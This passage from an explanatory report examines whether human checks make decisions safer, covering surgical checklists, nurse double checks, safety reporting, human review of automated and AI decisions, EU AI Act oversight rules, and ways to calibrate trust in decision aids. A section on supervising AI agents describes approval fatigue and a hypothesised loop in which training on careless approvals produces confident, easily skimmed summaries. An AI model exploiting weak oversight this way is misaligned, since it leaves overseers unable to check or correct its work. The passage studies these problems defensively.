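Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives there, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

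Some critics think Ontario's hospitals used the checklist badly. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, a figure that often came from a nurse who worked in the theatre. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted this figure in an editorial, which The Hospitalist excerpted in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A team can tick every box without stopping to listen. However, 97 of the Ontario hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist. Use was also imperfect in the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, where the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps they tracked rose from 34% to only 57%.

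The eight hospitals also had more room to improve. None had held formal team briefings before, and only two had routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries, though the fall in richer countries could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals already had to do many of the things on the list, and about 61% of their patients went home the same day.

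In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues argue that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. Halving deaths is more than all the items on the list should achieve together. Other things may also have improved between the two periods. In the eight hospitals, the researchers had told local staff where their care was deficient, which might have helped even without a list. Urbach and colleagues add that staff tend to skip the checklist for the riskiest patients, so a study that counts only completed checklists will overstate their benefit. This warning is fair but does not explain the 2009 result, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients, whether or not their checklists were completed.

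The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so it has some of the same weaknesses. Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, randomising the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. Checklists can probably reduce complications where teams use them properly, but an order to use them and report compliance is not enough to ensure proper use.

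### When two people make the same mistake

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dangerous medicine. How much this helps depends on whether the second nurse catches what the first has missed:

errors that get through = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each nurse working carefully and alone misses 10% of errors.

| Arrangement | First nurse misses | Second misses, of those | Errors that get through |
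|---|---|---|---|
| One careful nurse | 10% | no second check | 10% |
| Two careful, independent nurses | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |
| The second always copies the first | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Independent, but each relies on the other | 32% | 32% | 10% |

Trust can undermine a double check even when the nurses work separately. In the last row, neither nurse copies the other, but each takes less care because a colleague is also checking. If this makes each miss about three times as many errors, two nurses catch no more errors than one checking alone.

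A nurse who holds up a syringe and asks "ten millilitres, right?" invites a colleague to agree without checking. To check independently, the colleague has to work out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer. Even then, both may be wrong if the prescription is wrong.

In practice, double checks seem to catch far fewer errors than they could. In an Australian trial published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse therefore removed about 29% of errors, compared with 90% for the careful, independent checker in the example. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,200 doses to prevent one error. Some errors may have happened after the check, when a second nurse could not have caught them.

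Double checks did better in a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), who gave 43 pairs of nurses medicines with planted errors. Nurses checking alone noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight 9% of the time, while pairs noticed it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. Two nurses checking independently at the single-nurse rates would catch about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials, so the pairs did at least as well as two independent checkers. But the trial was small, and nurses may check more carefully in a simulation than on a busy ward.

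Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, the second nurse rarely checked independently, and these checks were not associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check. Those nurses may have been more careful in other ways, but the difference suggests people check better when they see a reason to.

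### Is some distrust good for safety?

Conchie and Donald (2008) argue in *The functions and development of safety-specific trust and distrust* that trust and distrust between colleagues can each help or harm safety, and that good safety needs both. People tell colleagues they trust about problems sooner, but they also scrutinize them less. Safety professionals often assume instead that trust is good and distrust is bad.

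*The role of distrust in offshore safety performance* (2006) surveyed 203 British offshore gas workers and found that distrust predicted safety performance better than trust did. This doesn't establish that distrust makes people safer, because distrust could predict bad performance as well as good. The survey supports measuring distrust separately from trust, but it is only weak evidence for encouraging distrust.

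People can trust and distrust a colleague at the same time if the two attitudes apply to different things. A nurse may be sure that a colleague is honest and still doubt their arithmetic at the end of a night shift. *Explicit and implicit trust within safety culture* (2006) found that workers who scored higher on an indirect measure of trust also tended to score higher on an indirect measure of distrust, which suggests that distrust is more than a lack of trust. *Trust and distrust in safety leadership* (2011) found that honesty was the most important quality in how both attitudes develop. Colleagues may therefore mind less if someone checks their calculations because of doubts about their accuracy than if someone doubts their honesty.

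The safety researcher Andrew Hale proposed the term "creative mistrust" for a questioning attitude towards technology, systems and procedures. Mitchell (2008), in *The necessity of trust and 'creative mistrust' for developing a safe culture*, extends it to colleagues' work, because even the most competent people make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. One example is an independent check that engineers have properly isolated a machine before anyone works on it. Mitchell adds that people will raise doubts only if they trust their colleagues to listen. On this view, "distrust" is a misleading word, because people are doubting their colleagues' actions, not their intentions.

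### Blame and honest reporting

Distrust does most damage when workers don't trust the managers who will judge them. Bennett (2012) argues in *Distrust Fund* that people who fear blame keep quiet, and cites a study of British train companies in which a strong focus on blame threatened to make staff less willing to report near misses. Bennett also surveyed 433 pilots and found that they were reluctant to talk to managers about stress and fatigue. Some also hesitated to confide in the doctors who certify them as fit to fly. One said the doctor had "the capacity to take my flying licence away", so it was rational to keep quiet.

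Trust alone may not be enough to make people report near misses. When Mitchell surveyed maintenance workers at a large transport organisation, their willingness to report near misses was unrelated to how much they trusted colleagues, supervisors or managers. It was strongly related to what they expected to follow a report, including paperwork, disciplinary action or no change at all. Managers who want more reports may therefore achieve more by shortening the form and visibly fixing reported problems than by appealing for trust.

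In 2001, a Danish law gave confidentiality and protection from punishment to air traffic controllers and pilots who reported their mistakes, and made failing to report an offence. In the first year, Danish controllers reported 40 to 50 cases of aircraft coming too close together, up from about 15 the year before. Most of the increase probably came from incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, since flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous. For the same reason, a hospital ward with few reported errors may be less safe than one with many. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that nursing units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes.

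### Checking the work without doubting the person

Read-back is a routine check that nobody takes personally. The listener repeats an instruction and the speaker confirms or corrects it, however much they trust each other. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had hospital laboratory staff ask for a read-back when they phoned in important results. The read-backs exposed errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5%), which staff corrected immediately.

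Read-back works only if the speaker listens to the reply and both understand the words in the same way. At Tenerife, the KLM copilot said in his read-back that the aircraft was taking off, but the controller didn't understand this. The Spanish investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. Read-back also can't show that an instruction is right. Over Überlingen, a perfect read-back of the controller's order to descend would not have prevented the collision. To stop a wrong instruction from being followed, crews need permission to challenge it.

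Confidential reporting deals with mistakes that nobody challenged in time. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from American pilots and controllers on behalf of the FAA and removed the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person files a report within 10 days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust with an admission. Flin and Burns note that this trust is fragile, because disciplining one person over a report could stop others from coming forward.

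## Does a human check make an automated decision safer?

Many organisations have a person review and approve a machine's decisions to guard against its mistakes, much as crew training gives a copilot a way to stop a captain's. The reviewer may know something the machine doesn't, may see at once that an odd result is wrong, and can answer for the decision afterwards. Whether this makes decisions safer depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches and how many of its correct decisions are overturned.

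### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need some evidence that didn't come from the machine. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had little information that the computer had not already used. A detective who looks at the same two photographs as the face-search software is in much the same position.

The people who check automated decisions also need skill. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically either an expert in the work itself or someone trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist can recognise a tumour but may not know which scans the software tends to get wrong, and a specialist in software failures may not recognise the tumour.

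Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Whoever approved the strike on the school in Minab may have had the same problem.

A reviewer who finds an error also needs the authority to reject the decision. If workers have to justify every rejection to a manager but never an approval, approving is easier. Most checks find nothing, so reviewers also need a reason to look. In the Australian children's hospital, nurses' voluntary double checks seemed to work better than compulsory ones.

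### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Machine errors that remain | Correct decisions overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 (2.0%) |
| Catches 20% of errors | 160 | 0 | 160 (1.6%) |
| Catches 80% of errors | 40 | 0 | 40 (0.4%) |
| Catches 80% but overturns 3% of correct decisions | 40 | 294 | 334 (3.3%) |

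A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the cases they examine will catch only about 20% of all errors if they have so many cases that they examine a quarter and approve the rest unread.

The last reviewer is just as good at spotting errors but leaves more mistakes than the machine would alone. If m is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, then:

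total error rate = m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × w

The reviewer reduces errors only if w, the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes, is less than m × c ÷ (1 − m), where m is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. The limit here is about 1.6%. If the machine improved until it erred in only 0.2% of cases, the limit would fall to about 0.16%. A reviewer who was useful when the hospital bought the system may therefore do harm after an upgrade, unless they wrongly change fewer correct decisions.

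Counting all errors equally can be misleading because some do more harm than others. The last reviewer corrects 160 errors and creates 294. That is still worthwhile if each of the machine's errors does more than 1.8 times as much harm as each of the reviewer's. For example, needlessly delaying an arrest usually does less harm than jailing the wrong person. The reviewer can also do better by asking for more evidence instead of overturning the decision, if there is time to wait for it.

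### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which tested older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much performance varies. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

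The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, and scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

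The same researchers published a newer synthesis in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 below with outliers removed. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 may be too high. But the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement on the overall pattern more convincing.

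Neither review tested human approval as a safeguard against rare disasters. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, but the experiments measured ordinary performance. A small loss of average accuracy may be justified if it prevents one catastrophe. A hospital also may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will be better on its own patients. The reviews do rule out the assumption that a person with the final say will generally improve on a more accurate machine. Doctors with GPT-4 likewise scored far below GPT-4 alone.

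The 2026 review found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments may explain the difference, and the 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. But dividing the work in advance at least means the person doesn't have to decide in every case whether to trust the machine.

### What European law requires

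The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the system automatically.

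Awareness gives only partial protection. Skitka's warnings to students about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omissions.

Effective oversight is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check for it. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but to find out whether its overseers would press it at the right time, the inspector must measure how many of the system's errors they catch and how many of its correct decisions they overturn.

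The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police in some countries may therefore be exempt, although a wrong match can put someone in jail.

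Two people can also make the same mistake. Suppose an innocent person closely resembles the offender, and each verifier would wrongly confirm the match 60% of the time. Both would confirm it 36% of the time if their judgements were independent, but 54% of the time if they compared the same photographs and the second agreed with 90% of the first's confirmations. Requiring the verifiers to work separately stops the second from copying the first, but does not give them different evidence. A department could satisfy the rule and gain more protection by having one of them find out where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

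None of these requirements applies yet. The start date for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes biometric identification, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

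### Does oversight protect the public or the system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examines 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do what the policies require, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency criticized for using a bad risk score, or the company that sold it, can respond that an official makes the final decision.

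*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that gives evidence of the first flaw. People who saw an algorithm's score decided no more accurately than before, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. The Spanish officers who rarely changed VioGén's risk levels may be another example.

However, "can't" does not hold in every setting. A faulty computerised procedure did not mislead the reactor crew whose plant had trained them to check every step. Green's proposal allows for such cases. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review that justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the institution, which chooses the system and the workload, instead of on the official who receives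 the result.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. After Three Mile Island, newspaper headlines blamed human error, and the confusing control room got less attention. Air France 447 shows how certification can contribute to this. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

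Elish's newest case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while the software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

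The driver was partly to blame, since reports indicated that a television programme was streaming on the driver's phone. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, and people do this sort of monitoring badly.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample, because by the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Official investigators also tend to look beyond the explanations in early headlines, as they did after Three Mile Island and Air France 447. Elish writes mainly about public perceptions, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Still, the US Navy's public summary of the Gettysburg shootdown, which listed poor teamwork but not the failed equipment, suggests that this still happens.

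### Why keep a person involved?

One reply to these objections is that someone has to be responsible. A commander who must sign an order has a reason to ask for evidence, and a victim's family has someone to question. But holding someone responsible is fair only if they had real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two tests for this. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, and "tracing" requires that someone can follow that behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A Patriot operator who never learned that the computer misclassified aircraft would fail the tracing test. The responsible person may instead be whoever set the computer's criteria or cut the crew's training.

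Another reason for a human check is that designers can't foresee every combination of events. A person may notice that something important is missing from the machine's calculation, as Petrov did. This is a good argument for sending unusual cases to people, but a weaker one for having a person approve thousands of ordinary cases, which may make them less alert when an unusual one arrives.

People also need a way to contest decisions about themselves, as Angela Lipps did with her bank records. Someone who hears an appeal has new evidence and a definite reason to look for errors, both of which a routine approver often lacks, so an appeal may catch errors that the approval missed. But Lipps had already spent months in custody, and an appeal can't undo a missile strike. The need for appeals justifies human review after a decision, but irreversible decisions still need a good check beforehand.

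### Supervising AI agents

Approval is becoming harder as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, replace systems that give a single answer. An agent may search files, write code and send messages before its user sees a result. The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents repeatedly ask for permission, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users may also lose the skill they need to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned.

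Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries, which will make careless approval even more likely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives its user something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. Better explanations could help, but a tired user may not read them. Mitchell and colleagues also don't accept that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has demonstrated this, and people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that make them think.

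Their paper states a position and reports no new experiment, so the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. The fatigue the paper describes is plausible and fits the alarm studies, but evidence from other work on lasting loss of skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

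One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is bounded autonomy, which means specifying what an agent may do without asking. This could give users time to check each request properly. If a hypothetical agent asked for approval 200 times a day, spending two minutes on each request would take nearly seven hours, so a user would be more likely to spend five seconds. If it asked only about the ten actions that could do lasting harm, two minutes on each would take 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

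### Who acts, and who can stop it?

Organisations can divide authority between people and machines in three main ways, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes as having a person in, on or over the loop.

| Arrangement | Example | If the person does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises (in the loop) | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Nothing happens | The person approves without checking or rejects good advice |
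| The machine acts unless stopped (on the loop) | Patriot in automatic mode | The action goes ahead | The person notices an error too late |
| The machine acts alone within limits (over the loop) | A reactor's automatic shutdown | The action goes ahead | The limits are wrong, or nobody notices that the machine has gone beyond them |

The difference between Patriot's two modes matters most when the crew has no time to decide. A real missile may then get through if the system is in semi-automatic mode, and the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft if it is in automatic mode. Commanders can use the rule for acting on a warning to help them choose a mode in advance. Firing by default was much more dangerous in 2003, when many friendly aircraft were flying, than it would have been with only enemy missiles in the sky.

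A reactor can shut itself down without permission because a needless shutdown usually costs only money, while waiting for a person could be disastrous. Weapons rarely have an option that safe. An AI agent might reasonably draft a document without asking but need permission to delete the only copy.

Human review can also be more useful when a machine decides the easy cases alone. Suppose the machine in the earlier example can identify which of its 10,000 decisions are doubtful. It decides 9,000 alone, getting 45 wrong, and refers the other 1,000, which contain 155 errors, to the reviewer. The reviewer again catches 80% of errors and overturns 3% of correct decisions, which leaves 31 of the machine's errors and adds about 25 new ones. The total is about 101 errors, including the 45 in the unreviewed cases. That is about half the 200 errors the machine would make alone and less than a third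 of the 334 that remain when the same reviewer checks everything.

The gain depends on how well the machine flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. If its errors were spread evenly, the 1,000 referred cases would contain only 20 of them, and the reviewer would correct 16 while adding about 29 new ones. The Swedish screening trial used a similar division, but at least one radiologist still read every examination. When nobody sees the easy cases, the 45 errors among them can go unnoticed indefinitely. An organisation that gives a machine this much authority therefore needs a record of the machine's decisions and someone with the time to examine a random sample of them.

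## What brings trust into line with reliability?

Reviewers who are made more careful may reject more good advice as well as more bad, so their decisions aren't necessarily safer. Researchers have tried training, confidence displays, explanations and rules about who answers first. Any of these might change what people say about an aid, how often they follow its right or wrong advice, or how many of their final decisions are right.

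In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, information about a decision aid helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024). Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, in which remedies improved people's reliance in 7, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6.

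### Practising with an aid that fails

People can learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could call up the readings they needed to check the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it might fail. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the rest.

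In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training.

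The practice did not help students reject wrong advice. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants trained with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Afterwards they checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that staff may meet. Practice with missed sepsis alerts probably won't make a nurse better at spotting a wrong dose.

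Practice with wrong diagnoses can also reduce commission errors. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar simulation, in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis, as did two of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

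In the groups that worked with the aid longest, stated trust fell sharply after an early failure and then partly recovered. Students who had seen the early failure still checked more of the relevant readings throughout than those who had not (97% compared with 92%). But of the 11 students in the whole experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong, and four of those five seemed not to have taken the information in.

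Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training cannot prevent automation bias. They are right that it cannot eliminate the bias, but Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that it can reduce it. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because both experiments tested students within hours of the failures, while a pilot may go months between simulator sessions.

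### Showing how confident the machine is

A pilot who knows an aid's average reliability still doesn't know whether to believe its current advice. This matters when ice builds up on an aircraft, because ice on the wings or the tail can cause a stall, but each requires a different response. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had one that described the problem and nine had one that gave commands. Accurate information from the aids helped, but when the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if the aid gave commands.

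McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would do better if they could see an icing decision aid's confidence level. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

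The display therefore improved both the pilots' beliefs about the aid and their flying, which makes this stronger evidence than a questionnaire alone would be. But the benefit depends on the aid's confidence matching its accuracy, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it rates as 80% certain should be right. In unfamiliar icing conditions, the aid may report high confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and the display would then encourage the pilot to follow it.

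People may also stop looking at a display that is always on. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose monitoring how people use a system and prompting them only when their behaviour suggests too much or too little trust. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, every type of prompt the pair tried in their 2020 experiment improved calibration compared with no prompt.

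### Using other AI models to check the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. These doctors, like those in the team's earlier trial, had training in AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case.

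According to the trial's plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers set the light by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered the whole diagnostic process, but the final diagnosis counted most. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, the best diagnosis earned 18 points and most other correct items earned one.

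The overall score combines the cues' effects on cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, doctors scored about 15 points better on those. With advice that was wrong in 5% of cases instead of 50%, the average gain would then be only about 0.8 points. If the cues had also lowered scores by one point on each case with right advice, they would do slightly more harm than good at that error rate. The trial is good evidence that the cues helped with this mix of cases, but it doesn't show how much they would help with a more reliable aid. The doctors also saw both cues together, so either the general accuracy figure or the coloured light could have produced most of the benefit.

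The light can also be wrong. GPT-5.1 helped judge advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and models from different companies may share mistakes because they are trained on similar material. The planted errors may also have been easier to detect than natural ones, since GPT-5.1 was judging advice that someone had altered rather than its own mistake.

Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors catch half of all wrong advice without a cue. With a poor cue, they catch 80% of the wrong advice it flags but only 20% of what it misses, because the lack of a warning reassures them.

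| Cue | Caught after a flag | Caught without a flag | Total caught per 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flags 80% of wrong answers | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Flags 40% of wrong answers | 32 | 12 | 44 |

In this example, a cue that flags fewer than half the errors is worse than no cue. A hospital could measure what share of errors its cue flags by running it on past cases in which the AI was wrong.

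A prompt that works in a small trial may also fail in routine care. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes electronic health record prompts that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older patients with diabetes. A pilot in two clinics improved adherence by about 5 percentage points, but a later randomised trial found no benefit. The prompts did not concern AI advice, but busy doctors could ignore a coloured light for the same reasons.

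### Do explanations expose mistakes?

An explanation could help people spot a bad recommendation by revealing the reasoning behind it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some of them deliberately biased. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI's prediction.

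Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Sound AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with explanations in the form of image highlights. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. This 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from explanations lowering accuracy by a further 2.7 points to raising it by 7.2 points, which would still undo only part of the 11.3-point loss.

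Written reasoning might be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats, with any mistakes it made left in. The ranges in the table show how the results varied depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong.

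| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise mistakes. That fits the comparison with the five-diagnosis list, which may have seemed complete and discouraged radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, so recognising mistakes doesn't seem to explain the difference between those two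 formats.

Part of that difference came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists usually followed right answers, so this could account for more than half of the 7-point gap. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step group still did better. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all formats or wrong in all of them, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison left out the cases where the format might have mattered most. The experiment supports giving reasons rather than a list, but it is weak evidence that reasons expose errors, because the figure for wrong advice in the step-by-step group rests on only four cases.

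### Answering before the advice appears

Designers can also make people think before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. People had to give their own answer first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. The 199 online participants were asked to choose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

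Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An organisation that chose software by staff preference might therefore choose the version that least protects staff from over-reliance. The designs also brought more benefit to people who enjoy demanding thinking, although people who dislike it may need more help.

Giving an initial answer before seeing the AI's also takes time. In a radiology department that reads 20,000 scans a year, an extra minute on each adds up to 333 hours. The benefits are also less certain in medicine, where Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between doctors who answered before the AI and those who answered after it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. An initial answer is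 therefore most useful where the user is about as accurate as the aid and has time to think.

Asking for an initial answer also affects research on reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people could decide both before and after seeing the advice. This lets researchers count changes of mind, but it also means that participants have thought about the problem before they see the advice. People who see the advice first, as many do at work, may rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

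### Working without the aid, and planted tests

Regular work without an aid can preserve skill and show people how well they perform alone. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The operators Lee and Moray studied compared their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, so hand flying might also help pilots decide when to use automation, though there is less evidence for this benefit than for preserving skill.

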